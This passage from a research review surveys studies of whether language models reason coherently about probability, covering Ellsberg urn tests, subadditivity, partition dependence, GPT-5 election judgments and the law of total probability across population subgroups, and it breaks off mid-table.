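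Bini and colleagues tried to make the answers more rational by telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. Across all twelve models and all six questions, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors instead lowered it by 3.9 points. Bini and colleagues call the effects modest. The expected utility instruction isn't much help for the Ellsberg question, because an expected utility maximiser who thinks the colours equally likely may choose urn C both times, as the theory has no rule for breaking ties.

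### One colour, in a shuffled order

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, shuffled the order of the urns but left out the second colour. They tested the open models Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and Olmo 3 (7 billion). Some of these are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They ran Qwen3 both with and without these steps.

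In a typical prompt, the known urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the unknown urn held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Either urn paid $30 for a red ball and nothing otherwise. Tak and colleagues varied the prize and the wording, and measured how often the model chose the known urn. They switched off random sampling, so differences between answers came from the prompts.

Most models chose the known urn nearly every time, which Tak and colleagues describe as far stronger ambiguity aversion than people usually show. The version of Olmo 3 without reasoning looked neutral at first, but it mostly chose by position, regardless of which urn was listed first. If the prompt had always listed the urns in the same order, such a model could have seemed completely ambiguity averse or completely ambiguity seeking.

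The result is more surprising given how the reasoning models handled known odds. Tak and colleagues had models choose between a certain sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payoff was 5% to 15% higher or lower. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoned first, it switched sharply from the certain sum to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff was larger. It took stated probabilities almost at face value, valued each extra dollar almost equally, and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

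A chooser like this should be indifferent between the two urns if it thinks red has an even chance in both. Because the order was random, we might then expect it to choose each urn about half the time. Its steady preference for the known urn could instead come from a belief that the unknown urn holds fewer red balls, a dislike of unknown odds, or a rule that ties go to the known urn. All three explanations fit the data because black was never the winning colour and both urns always offered the same prize.

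Tak and colleagues also tested four axioms that together imply expected utility when the odds are known:

- **Completeness:** the model should make the same choice when the two options swap places, for example between $100 today and $105 tomorrow.
- **Transitivity:** a model that prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A.
- **Continuity:** the model chose between a sure $20 and a lottery that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. As p rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, it should have switched only once.
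- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse the preference. A model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, if both lotteries otherwise pay $10.

Reasoning models followed these axioms more consistently than models that answered directly. But every lottery in the battery has known odds, so a model can pass all four tests and still make Ellsberg's choices. The continuity and independence prompts also included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, which could keep the independence test from detecting Allais's choices, which violate that axiom.

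### What induced sadness changes

Earlier research found that sadness makes people less ambiguity averse. Tak and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in a language model. They either told the model to act as a sad person or added a vector associated with sadness to its internal activity while it generated its answer.

The instruction made the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 slightly more likely to choose the known urn, while the vector made it less likely, especially when the prize was large. A stronger vector had a larger effect. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 also moved towards an even split when Tak and colleagues added the vector.

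An even split, however, could mean either that the model is neutral about ambiguity or that it can no longer follow the question. Tak and colleagues found that strong vectors can make choices between ordinary gambles less responsive to expected value. In one of their examples, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 repeatedly lost track of the question when given a vector for fear. To establish that sadness reduces ambiguity aversion, they would need to show that the model still picks the better urn when the known odds are clearly higher or lower than even.

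### Expected utility with a sensitivity parameter

Helzner gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, a larger set of urn gambles, but for a different purpose. He wanted to measure how reliably a model chooses the option with the highest expected utility. If V(r) is the expected utility of option r, the model chooses r with probability

P(r) = exp(α·V(r)) / [exp(α·V(1)) + … + exp(α·V(n))],

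where n is the number of options and α is the model's sensitivity to expected utility. At α = 0, every option is equally likely. As α grows, the best option wins more and more often. Helzner scales utilities so that the worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. If two gambles differ by 0.02 on this scale, a model with α = 110 picks the better one 90% of the time, and a model with α = 52 picks it 74% of the time.

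Helzner's *From Insurance to Urns* (2026) describes 30 gambles in three tiers, which paid between $0 and $3 depending on the colour of the ball drawn. Eight gambles gave the number of balls of every colour. Twelve gave limits on the number of balls of some colours. For example, one urn held 30 red balls and 60 others, including at least 15 black and at least 15 yellow. The remaining ten gave the number of balls of only one colour, as in Ellsberg's three-colour urn.

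The model first wrote an assessment of each gamble. It then chose from 100 menus of two to four gambles, shown in three different orders, for a total of 300 choices at each of five temperatures. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026) reports that the median estimate of α for GPT-4o fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 84 at temperature 1 and 52 at temperature 1.5.

Helzner ran the same kind of experiment on a second task, in which the models decided which insurance claims to investigate. The table shows the estimated change in α for each one-unit rise in temperature, with the probability that the true change is negative in brackets:

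| Model | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −25 (0.99) | −38 (0.98) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3 (0.56) | −15 (0.77) |

There is good evidence of a temperature effect for GPT-4o on both tasks, but not for Claude on either. Claude may still have one. On insurance claims, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 36 or more, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

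Helzner's method can't test for ambiguity aversion, because his statistical model assumes a single probability measure. It also estimates one α for all three tiers together. If GPT-4o marked down every gamble in the most ambiguous tier, the statistical model could account for this by giving those gambles lower probabilities of the better prizes. GPT-4o would then look like an expected utility maximiser with pessimistic beliefs. The statistical model is flexible enough to do this because it describes each of the 30 gambles by 32 numbers taken from the written assessment. Helzner's checks found no systematic mismatch between the statistical model and the choices, but such a flexible model could fit well even if GPT-4o were ambiguity averse.

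His α still helps interpret the other two studies. In a bet that pays a prize or nothing, expected utility is the chance of winning. Suppose a model has GPT-4o's α of 110 and values a bet on the unknown urn like a 45% chance of winning, rather than 50%. It would choose the known urn 99.6% of the time. A model that valued the unknown urn like a 20% chance would choose the known urn practically always. An Ellsberg test with a 50/50 urn would therefore give almost identical results for a model with a mild dislike of ambiguity and one with an extreme dislike. So the near-unanimous choices in Tak and colleagues' study show that models are more consistent than people, but not that they would give up more to avoid unknown odds.

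### Textbook answers and imitation

Ellsberg's question is famous and its usual answer appears in many textbooks, so a model may reproduce that answer without comparing the bets. Bini and colleagues' results on another famous question provide a useful comparison. In that question, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and many judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. All four benchmark models avoided that mistake in all 100 runs.

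Both results would be expected if the models handle probabilities well but dislike ambiguity, but memory could also explain them. Discussions of Linda usually explain why the popular answer is wrong, while discussions of Ellsberg's urns often report the popular choice without calling it a mistake. Ellsberg himself defended that choice as reasonable. A model that had learned both discussions could give the correct answer about Linda and the popular answer about the urns.

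A single example shows that a reasoning model may also treat a simple choice as an exam question. When Tak and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to choose between $20 and $30, its reasoning covered whether the user was testing it, what answer might be expected, and whether to say "indifferent" because it couldn't receive money. It eventually chose $30.

More broadly, models may be imitating people. Bini and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. Across their six questions, human-like answers were 27 percentage points more common in the large newer models than in the older ones. The researchers did not test the role of training directly, and newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

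Bini and colleagues found that information about human behaviour can affect a model's choices. On three questions from research on gains, losses and small probabilities, they added a summary of common human mistakes to the rational-investor instruction and told the models to avoid them. Compared with that instruction alone, human-like answers became about 20 points more common and rational answers 29 points less common. Describing a human pattern may encourage a model to reproduce it, even when the model is told to avoid it. Bini and colleagues instead suggest that the extra information overloaded the models.

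Imitation alone can't explain the models' choices, because models fail to reproduce some equally famous findings. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to buy it. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 did the reverse when Tak and colleagues asked it about ordinary goods such as mugs and notebooks, giving an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89. And none of Bini and colleagues' four benchmark models ever made the typical human choices about a 0.1% chance of winning or losing $5,000.

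A model might still imitate people on only some kinds of questions. This is hard to rule out with the standard urns because imitation and genuine ambiguity aversion would lead to the same choices. A better test would use bets where they would lead to different choices.

### A test that could separate the explanations

A decisive test would need bets on both colours, each in a separate conversation so that the model could not copy its earlier answer or use one bet to hedge the other. The prompt should say that someone filled the urn before anyone knew which colour would win, so that the model has less reason to suspect a trick. The order and labels of the urns should change at random.

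Researchers should vary the known urn's chance of winning instead of always splitting it evenly. They could go from 20% to 80% in steps of five points, then use one-point steps around the point where the model switches. This gives the matching probability for each colour. If the choices reflect a single probability measure, the matching probabilities for red and black must add up to one. For a model with even beliefs, a tie-breaking rule would affect only choices where the known urn offers exactly 50%. At 49%, the model would switch to the unknown urn.

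Two further bets could distinguish ambiguity aversion from imitation. In the first, the model chooses between a known 10% chance and a bet on one of ten colours in an unknown mix. A model that imitates people might choose the unknown bet, which Ellsberg expected many people to prefer, while a maxmin agent would choose the known chance. In the second, the model decides in advance how to bet after seeing two balls drawn, with replacement, from an unknown urn of two colours. If the balls differ in colour, a plan to bet on the first ball's colour wins 50% of the time, whatever the urn contains. A bet on the known urn would win only 49% of the time, so the main theories of ambiguity aversion recommend the 50% plan. But Kuzmics and colleagues ran an experiment close to Ellsberg's and found that people chose much as they do in his, which none of those theories could explain. A model that imitates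 people might therefore prefer the known urn.

The explanations then make different predictions. The matching probabilities below are examples, and the last two columns show which bet the model would choose:

| Explanation | Red | Black | Known 10% or one of ten colours | Known 49% or the 50% plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even beliefs, with ties going to the known urn | 0.50 | 0.50 | Known | 50% plan |
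| A belief that red is rarer | 0.45 | 0.55 | Depends on beliefs | 50% plan |
| Maxmin ambiguity aversion | 0.45 | 0.45 | Known | 50% plan |
| Imitation of people | 0.45 | 0.45 | Unknown | Known 49% |

A model that always picked the first option would have no matching probability, because its choices would not depend on the odds. A model might also respond to large differences in the odds but choose erratically across a wide middle range, which could mean that it has no settled ranking of the two bets. The philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted Ellsberg's example similarly. He thought that people may be unable to rank the known and unknown bets, and that the choices they make when forced to pick one need not reveal a preference.

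Researchers could check for memorised answers by keeping the structure of the bets but changing the story. Instead of choosing between urns, the model might choose between two suppliers for a user, one with a known record of on-time deliveries and one with no record. In a real market, a missing record can be a bad sign, so the prompt would have to explain how the second supplier was picked and should include a bet that pays if the delivery is late. If the two matching probabilities add up to 0.9 for urns but to 1 for suppliers, the urn result probably comes from familiar wording. If they add up to 0.9 in both cases, ambiguity aversion becomes more plausible.

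The test also needs a comparison with known odds, like the one Dembo and colleagues used with people. Researchers could estimate a language model's α from choices between gambles with stated probabilities and use it to predict how much random variation to expect when the odds are unknown. Only inconsistency beyond that level would count as a response to ambiguity. Helzner notes that his method could also accommodate theories of ambiguity aversion. The smooth model would be easier to fit than maxmin, whose worst-case rule creates sharp corners that his fitting software handles badly.

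Varying the wording of the prompt matters more than repeating it, because 100 runs of one prompt can all share the same quirk. For the same reason, researchers should treat the different wordings as the sample when they calculate the margin of error. With 25 wordings, 13 levels of known odds, two colours and two orders, they would need 1,300 conversations per model. They should also include current frontier models, because the models in these studies are all either small or from 2024 or earlier.

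## Whether the probabilities of the parts add up to the whole

An agent with a single probability measure must give an event the same probability as all its parts together. Researchers can check this without offering bets or waiting to see what happens. People often judge the parts of an event to be likelier in total than the whole, which psychologists call subadditivity. When Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked people about the cause of a randomly chosen death, the average answers for specific natural causes added up to 73%, but the average answer for "natural causes" was 58%.

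Support theory explains this by assuming that people judge descriptions of events, and not the events themselves. Each description has some support s, which depends on the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

A list of diseases brings more to mind than the words "natural causes", so naming the parts of an event increases its support. If there are only two descriptions, their shares still add up to one. But suppose there are three options with a support of 1 each. When someone judges one of them, they lump the other two together as "anything else", which has a support of, say, 1.5 instead of 2. Each option then gets 1/2.5 = 40%, and the total is 120%. The theory also predicts an unpacking effect, where "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" should seem likelier than "natural causes", although both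 phrases describe the same event.

The parts can also total less than the whole. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz discussed such superadditive judgments in 1999. A test should therefore report the direction of an error as well as its size.

### How splitting an option changes its total

The total probability that people or models give an event may depend on how many entries it takes up in a list of options. A single list can hide this effect, called partition dependence, because its numbers can still add up to 100%. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for whatever options are listed. They suspect that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little.

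The wording of a question can also suggest a list of possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than any other day next week?" suggests two, so people start from a probability of 1/2. "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven, and people's answers lean towards 1/7.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgments as a weighted sum of the support for an event and a prior belief that treats all options alike. Suppose someone is asked which continent will host a championship. The evidence supports Europe at 50%, Asia at 30% and elsewhere at 20%, but the person gives equal shares a weight of 0.3 and the evidence a weight of 0.7. With three options, Asia gets 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 31%. If the list splits Asia into China and the rest of Asia, each of the four entries starts from 1/4, and Asia's total rises to 0.3 × 2/4 +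 0.7 × 0.30 = 36%:

| How the question is asked | Europe | Asia | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One list of three options | 45% | 31% | 24% | 100% |
| One list of four, with Asia split in two | 42.5% | 36% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Three separate yes/no questions | 50% | 36% | 29% | 115% |

Both lists are coherent on their own, and the error appears only when we compare them. In the last row, each question has two possible answers, so each probability moves towards 50%. The habit that causes partition dependence in lists can therefore also cause subadditivity across separate questions.

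### Telling noise from a pull towards one half

Psychologists have a way to investigate the cause of such errors without knowing what anyone believes. They combine several answers into a sum that must be zero under any probability measure. Three of these probabilistic identities are:

- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0
- P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

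If answers are too high as often as they are too low, all three sums will average zero over many questions, even though individual sums differ from zero. Suppose instead that answers are pulled towards one half, so that each equals 0.15 + 0.7·P, as in the yes/no questions about the championship. Each positive term then adds an extra 0.15 to the sum, and each negative term subtracts 0.15. The first identity has two of each, so it still averages zero. The second has one surplus positive term and averages 0.15, and the third has two surplus positive terms and averages 0.30. In people's answers, the deviation is likewise near zero for balanced identities and about twice as large for two surplus terms as for one.

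Two theories of human judgment produce the same pull. In the Bayesian sampler model, a person imagines N cases, counts how many include the event, and combines the count with a prior belief centred on one half. The average answer is

E = [N·P + β] / (N + 2β),

where β is the strength of the prior. With N = 7 and β = 1.5, this is exactly 0.15 + 0.7·P. In the rival theory, probability theory plus noise, there is no prior, but the person misreads each imagined case with some probability. If that probability is 15%, the average answer is again 0.15 + 0.7·P. Misreading pushes a rare event's count up more often than down, so this kind of noise doesn't average out.

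To tell the theories apart, we can ask the same question repeatedly. For an impossible event, the Bayesian sampler never imagines a case in which it happens, so it answers 0.15 every time. Someone who misreads cases also averages 0.15, but the answers vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. More generally, the variance of repeated answers is E(1 − E)/N under the noise theory. Under the Bayesian sampler it is

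[E(1 − E) − c(1 − c)] / N, where c = β/(N + 2β).

Both formulas give an inverted U, in which answers vary most when they average 0.5 and least near the ends of the scale. But the Bayesian sampler's curve is lower and narrower.

### The first results on language models

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applied these methods to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now obsolete. It used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half about politics and society. The models gave a probability for each event and for combinations of the two, without writing any reasoning first. Zhu and Griffiths also repeated each question five times at temperature 1.

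All four models showed the human pattern. Their deviations from zero depended on the number of surplus terms, and repeated answers followed an inverted U. The larger model in each family deviated less and gave less variable answers, but no model was fully coherent.

The identities are better evidence for a pull towards one half than the inverted U is. If answers between 0 and 1 have mean E, their variance can be at most E(1 − E), which is itself an inverted U, so answers near either end have little room to vary. The data don't show which of the two theories fits better. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian sampler on theoretical grounds, because under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is equivalent to Bayesian inference about the hidden process that generated the text. One of those assumptions is that the model truthfully reports the probability it has inferred. They also suggest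 that the human-like pattern is inherent in models trained to predict the next word.

In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion from much simpler models. They trained small networks from scratch on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which act like "comes before" and "comes after". Each training text was consistent, but different texts could put the same names in different orders.

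After this training, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation already added up to one. That may be an easy test in a language where negation only swaps one symbol for another. The models did poorly on the multiplication rule, which requires P(A and B) = P(A)·P(B given A), and on commutativity, which requires "A and B" to have the same probability as "B and A". Some models also violated more than 15% of the transitivity constraints, for example by placing a before b and b before c, but c before a.

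Texts that are each consistent can lead to such circles. Suppose one text gives the order abc, another bca and a third cab. Two of the three texts place a before b, two place b before c, and two place c before a. As probabilities, these 2/3 figures are coherent, because they describe an even mixture of the three orders. But a model that picks the majority order for each pair ends up with contradictory beliefs.

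Betz and Richardson then had the models generate texts from their own provisional beliefs and train on them. This greatly reduced violations of multiplication and commutativity, and also reduced violations of transitivity. When the researchers introduced a new fact that contradicted the original texts, models that continued this self-training learned it without a significant loss of probabilistic coherence, while models that trained only on the new fact became much less coherent. The experiment shows that a network can acquire fairly coherent probabilities from text alone, but the language it used could express only an order, and even so Betz and Richardson describe their models as at most "noisy Bayesian agents".

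### GPT-5 compared with 553 people

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, March 2026) used a much stronger model. It drew on a survey that other researchers had run shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, using answers from 553 participants who each gave 78 probabilities for results in three states. Some questions were about a single state ("Biden wins Ohio"), and others joined two results with "and", "or" or "given".

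Imannezhad and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025. They ran it once per participant, telling it to answer as a person of the same age, gender, education and home state, and as if the result were still unknown. In the table, A and B are results in two different states:

| Check | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Trump wins" plus "Biden wins" in one state: average gap from 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
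| The four possible combinations of winners in two states: average gap from 1 | 1.250 | 0.00108 |
| "A and B" judged likelier than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors in which "A and B" beat both | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "A or B" judged less likely than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of those errors in which "A or B" lost to both | 39.9% | 0.5% |

The human figure for two states is too large for a pull towards one half alone to explain. If people answered 50% to all four combinations, the total would be 2, a gap of only 1.

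GPT-5's totals are almost perfect, but the procedure made this easier. The six single-state questions came first, and each prompt included GPT-5's seven most recent answers. When GPT-5 estimated Trump's chances in Ohio, its prompt often included the figure it had given for Biden, which it could subtract from 100%. Imannezhad and colleagues chose the seven-answer window to imitate human memory. They doubt that this choice mattered much, but they did not test other lengths. The result shows that GPT-5 keeps its answers consistent within a conversation, but we can't infer that it would do so across separate conversations.

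The totals also hide errors. If a model rates "A and B" likelier than A, its probabilities for "A and B" and "A and not B" must add up to more than its probability for A. GPT-5 made this kind of error in almost a fifth of its "and" questions. Many of these errors may be tiny, since even a one-point excess counts. GPT-5 rated Trump almost certain to win Missouri, putting him 82 points ahead of Biden there on average. The chance that he wins both Missouri and Ohio is therefore nearly the same as the chance that he wins Ohio, so a small fluctuation can reverse their order.

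GPT-5 sessions with more "and" errors also had more "or" errors, with a correlation of 0.97, while the correlation for people was only 0.03. Imannezhad and colleagues think a single mechanism may cause both errors in GPT-5. They compare it to an early "quantum" model of judgment, in which thinking about one event changes how a person judges the next. They acknowledge that the correlation could also arise because GPT-5 made so few errors.

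A simpler explanation is that the two fallacies are the same error, which would also account for their almost equal rates. "Trump wins both Ohio and Missouri" is the opposite of "Biden wins Ohio or Missouri". If GPT-5's probabilities for opposites add up to 100%, then whenever it rates the first statement above "Trump wins Ohio", it must rate the second below "Biden wins Ohio".

Memory of the real result is unlikely to explain GPT-5's coherence, because GPT-5 put Trump about 10 points ahead in Georgia, which Biden won. Imannezhad and colleagues also ran 100 sessions about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates. The rates of "and" and "or" errors fell to 12.9% and 14.7%, and the probabilities of opposite outcomes added up as well as before. These results are evidence against Zhu and Griffiths' suggestion that human-like incoherence is inherent in next-word prediction, since GPT-5 is also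 built on it.

### Three labels, ten questions

In September 2026, two studies tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe whose main output is probabilities. Given a description of a case and a question, Jev returns a probability for "yes" or for each option in a list. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gave it 160 cases with three possible labels each. In 100 cases, the question was whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the other 60, it was whether passages from a medical study support the answer yes, no or maybe.

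Each question stated that exactly one label applied. Li and colleagues asked separately whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was Y or Z, for each of the three labels. They also asked Jev to choose from the full list. For comparison, they put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from August 2026, with its reasoning switched off:

| Check | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen3.8, token probabilities |
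|---|---|---|---|
| Average total for the three labels, asked separately | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| "X" plus "not X": average gap from 1 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| "X" plus "Y or Z": average gap from 1 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| "Y or Z" minus "not X": average difference | 0 | −0.050 | −0.063 |
| Same label in a yes/no question and in the list: average gap | 0 | 0.091 | 0.131 |

Random variation can't account for Jev's errors. Li and colleagues estimated from repeated requests that if a coherent system varied as much as Jev, its probabilities for "X" and "not X" would add up to within 0.013 of one. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to more than one in 159 of the 160 cases, so a bettor could have profited in those cases by selling Jev a bet on each label.

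On average, Jev's errors look much like a pull towards one half. Because exactly one of three labels applies, coherent answers must average 1/3 for single labels and 2/3 for pairs. Jev's answers averaged 0.047 too high for single labels and 0.043 too low for "Y or Z" pairs. A pull that turned each probability P into c + (1 − 2c)·P would raise the first average and lower the second by c/3, so c would be about 0.14. Jev's answers for the three single labels therefore add up to about 114% on average, close to the 115% for the three yes/no answers in the invented example about continents.

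But a uniform pull can't be the whole explanation. It should lower "not X" by as much as "Y or Z", but Jev's "not X" answers were about right on average. With c = 0.14, Jev should also never go below 14%, yet some of its answers were more extreme. Support theory doesn't fully explain the answers either. It correctly predicts a total above one for three labels, but its unpacking effect would give "Y or Z" a higher probability than "not X", and both models gave it a lower one.

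Qwen3.8's token probabilities are superadditive, meaning that the probabilities of the parts add up to less than the probability of the whole. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model favoured "no" both when asked whether the label was X and when asked whether it was not X. When Li and colleagues asked it to state a probability instead, the average gap fell from 0.293 to 0.122 and reversed direction, with Qwen3.8 favouring "yes" to both questions in 47 pairs and "no" to both in 10. Much of the apparent incoherence therefore comes from how the researchers measured the probabilities.

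Some of the incoherence may also come from wording. Jev's answers to "not X" and "Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, differed by 0.060 on average. That is about as far as the sum of its answers to "X" and "not X" was from 1. Li and colleagues did not test other phrasings of the same question, so they can't separate a failure to handle negation from general sensitivity to wording.

### Broad categories and their contents

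Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested Jev and a small open model called Laya on 2,500 short texts, mostly requests to a digital assistant. Each text had a specific label, such as "pay bill", within a broad category, such as "banking". Joy asked each model for the probabilities of the broad categories and, separately, of all the specific labels. The probability of a category should equal the sum of the probabilities of its labels.

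One text was the question "How far is the service line from the net in tennis?" Its correct label is "distance", in the category "numeric". When asked directly, Jev gave "numeric" a probability of 71%, but its probabilities for the individual numeric labels added up to 83%. Laya gave "numeric" 97% when asked directly, but its probabilities for the numeric labels added up to 0.3%, because it put 94% on "sport" when given the full list of labels.

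Joy measured the disagreement by total variation, which is the share of probability that would have to move between categories to make the two sets of answers match:

| Set of texts | Categories | Specific labels | Jev | Laya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (factual questions) | 6 | 50 | 0.219 | 0.424 |
| CLINC150 (requests) | 10 | 150 | 0.349 | 0.587 |
| MASSIVE (requests) | 18 | 60 | 0.257 | 0.689 |

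Jev's two sets of answers disagreed most on CLINC150, and partition dependence in the form of a constant pull towards equal shares would not explain this. Such a pull can create disagreement when some categories have more labels than others, because those categories take up more of the longer list. But every category in CLINC150 has exactly 15 labels, so equal shares would give each category one tenth in both questions.

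The category names are a likelier cause in at least some cases. When a user asked for help with an electricity bill, Jev gave "pay bill" 100%. Given only the broad categories, it favoured "utility" and gave "banking", the official category for "pay bill", 0%. Jev may have interpreted the request correctly but read "utility" in its everyday sense. If so, the two questions described different events, and the mismatch is not evidence of incoherent beliefs about the request itself.

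The order of the options also matters, especially for Laya. Joy reshuffled the specific labels for 30 CLINC150 texts, and this alone moved 0.554 of Laya's probability between labels, almost as much as the disagreement in the table. For Jev it moved only 0.062. Laya's answers may therefore be too unstable to show much about how its probabilities for the parts relate to the whole. Jev's mismatch is much larger than the effect of order.

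Joy also calculated each label's probability in two steps, by multiplying the probability of its category by the probability of the label within that category. This is a simple case of averaging over cases. On CLINC150, choosing the label with the highest result, instead of choosing from the full list, cut Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% but raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%. A user therefore can't tell from a mismatch between the two methods which one to trust.

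### Which violations have shrunk

The clearest improvement is in stated probabilities for an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100%. In Freedman and Toni's test, GPT-4o's totals were off by more than 10 points in 59% of pairs. Totals from Qwen3.8's stated probabilities were off by that much in 12% of pairs and Jev's in 19%, while GPT-5's were almost never off within a conversation. The questions were different, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but the difference is large. GPT-5 also almost never judged "A and B" more likely than both A alone and B alone, a mistake people often made.

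Errors across larger sets of answers have lasted longer. Jev's gap rose from 0.064 to 0.141 when the check covered three labels instead of a label and its negation. Its answers for the same label still differed by 9 points between a yes/no question and a list, and rescaling the yes/no answers to add up to one did not narrow the difference. Its answers for broad and specific categories differed even more. GPT-5 still made errors with "and" and "or", though these may often have been small.

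Token probabilities are not clearly more coherent in newer models. For Qwen3.8, a recent model, two thirds of the pairs had token probabilities that missed the correct total by more than 10 points. Li and colleagues ran it without reasoning and suggest that larger models, or models that reason first, may be more coherent. A fair test would ask a current frontier model Jev's ten questions with reasoning switched on, each in a separate conversation.

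## Whether answers agree when a question is split into cases

A traveller who wonders whether a flight will be late might estimate the chance of a delay with fog and without fog, then weight the two by the chance of fog. The law of total probability requires the result to match the traveller's direct estimate. If exactly one of several cases z must hold, then

P(X) = Σ P(z)·P(X | z),

where P(X | z) is the probability of X given that z holds, and Σ adds up the terms for all the cases. Each term is the probability of "X and z". These are the parts of X, so they must add up to P(X).

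Suppose a model estimates that 50% of a city's residents support a new tram line. In other conversations, it estimates that 40% of residents have no car, and that support is 80% among them and 45% among those with one. These estimates imply overall support of 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 59%. The answers would agree if the direct estimate rose to 59%, if support among residents with a car fell to 30%, or if the share without a car fell to about 14%. But a direct estimate below 45% or above 80% would be incoherent for any share of residents without a car, because an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers being averaged.

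This test involves conditional probabilities as well as a check that parts add up, so a researcher has to ask the model to suppose that something is true. As Joy points out, that changes the instructions, so a mismatch may partly reflect how the model interprets the supposition.

### Splitting a population into ever finer groups

Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, tested models using binary trees, which split a population in two (say, by sex), then split each half in two again (say, by age), and so on. Three rounds give eight groups, and six give 64. The researchers described each group to a model in words, asked for an estimate, and combined the estimates, weighting each by its group's share of the population. If the model is coherent, the combined estimate stays the same after every round, whichever attribute is used first.

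Wolf and colleagues found widespread violations across several subjects and state-of-the-art models. With prompts that describe particular kinds of people, totals rebuilt from finer groups were often closer to data from real people than the model's direct estimate was. The researchers call this the macro fallacy. It persisted when they changed the structure of the tree or the quantity to estimate. Implicit prompting, a different style of prompt, recovered part of the improvement. Wolf and colleagues conclude that models contain information about groups that they don't reliably use when asked about the whole population.

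Another possible explanation is that averaging cancels errors. If a model's errors for 64 equally large groups were independent and equally variable, the error of the total would typically be an eighth as large as the error for one group. A fair test would therefore compare the rebuilt total with the average of many direct answers.

In practice, a model's errors are far from independent. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had current GPT and Claude models predict the results of US polls, both for the whole population and for twenty groups defined by traits such as age or party. A model's errors for a group correlated with its errors for the whole population at 0.68 to 0.89. If the errors for different groups correlated with one another at 0.8, averaging any number of equally accurate group estimates would remove at most 20% of the mean squared error.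 Cancellation could then explain only a small advantage for totals rebuilt from group estimates.

The law also can't detect an error that is the same in every group and in the whole population. A model that overstates support by ten points everywhere still satisfies it. Bang and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2's predictions for groups were about as accurate as polling 27 random members of each group. When they instead took the real result for the whole population and added the model's predicted difference between the group and the population, the estimates were as accurate as polling 116 members. The model was much better at predicting how groups differ than at predicting the overall level of support.

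Estimating a total from simulated individuals works less well than Wolf and colleagues' results might suggest. Bang and colleagues found that a panel of sixteen simulated people did not consistently beat a direct estimate. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had the older GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as each of 100 imaginary people. On average, 46% of the answers would have had to change to match the real survey, compared with 22% for GPT-4o's direct estimate of the distribution.

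This happens because a simulated person tends to give the same answer every time. Jang and colleagues put each question to the same simulated person 50 times, and all 50 answers were identical for 57% of the combinations of person and question. If 60% of every group supports the tram line and each simulated member gives the majority answer, total support is 100%.

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) suggests why training might encourage this. If a model has to match the opinion of an unknown person, and opinion is split 60/40, always giving the majority view succeeds 60% of the time, while answering in proportion succeeds only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). A simulated person's single answer is therefore a poor estimate of P(X | z), and a mismatch between such answers and a direct estimate doesn't show that the model's probabilities violate the law of total probability.

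### Cases that the model has to infer

A survey prompt states which group a person belongs to. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested cases that a model has to infer from evidence. The test was motivated by Scientist AI, a proposed system that could answer questions by averaging over possible explanations. It has four families of items:

| Family | What the model reads | What it has to infer |
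|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports from one to three sources, with their track records | Whether a source is careful or careless |
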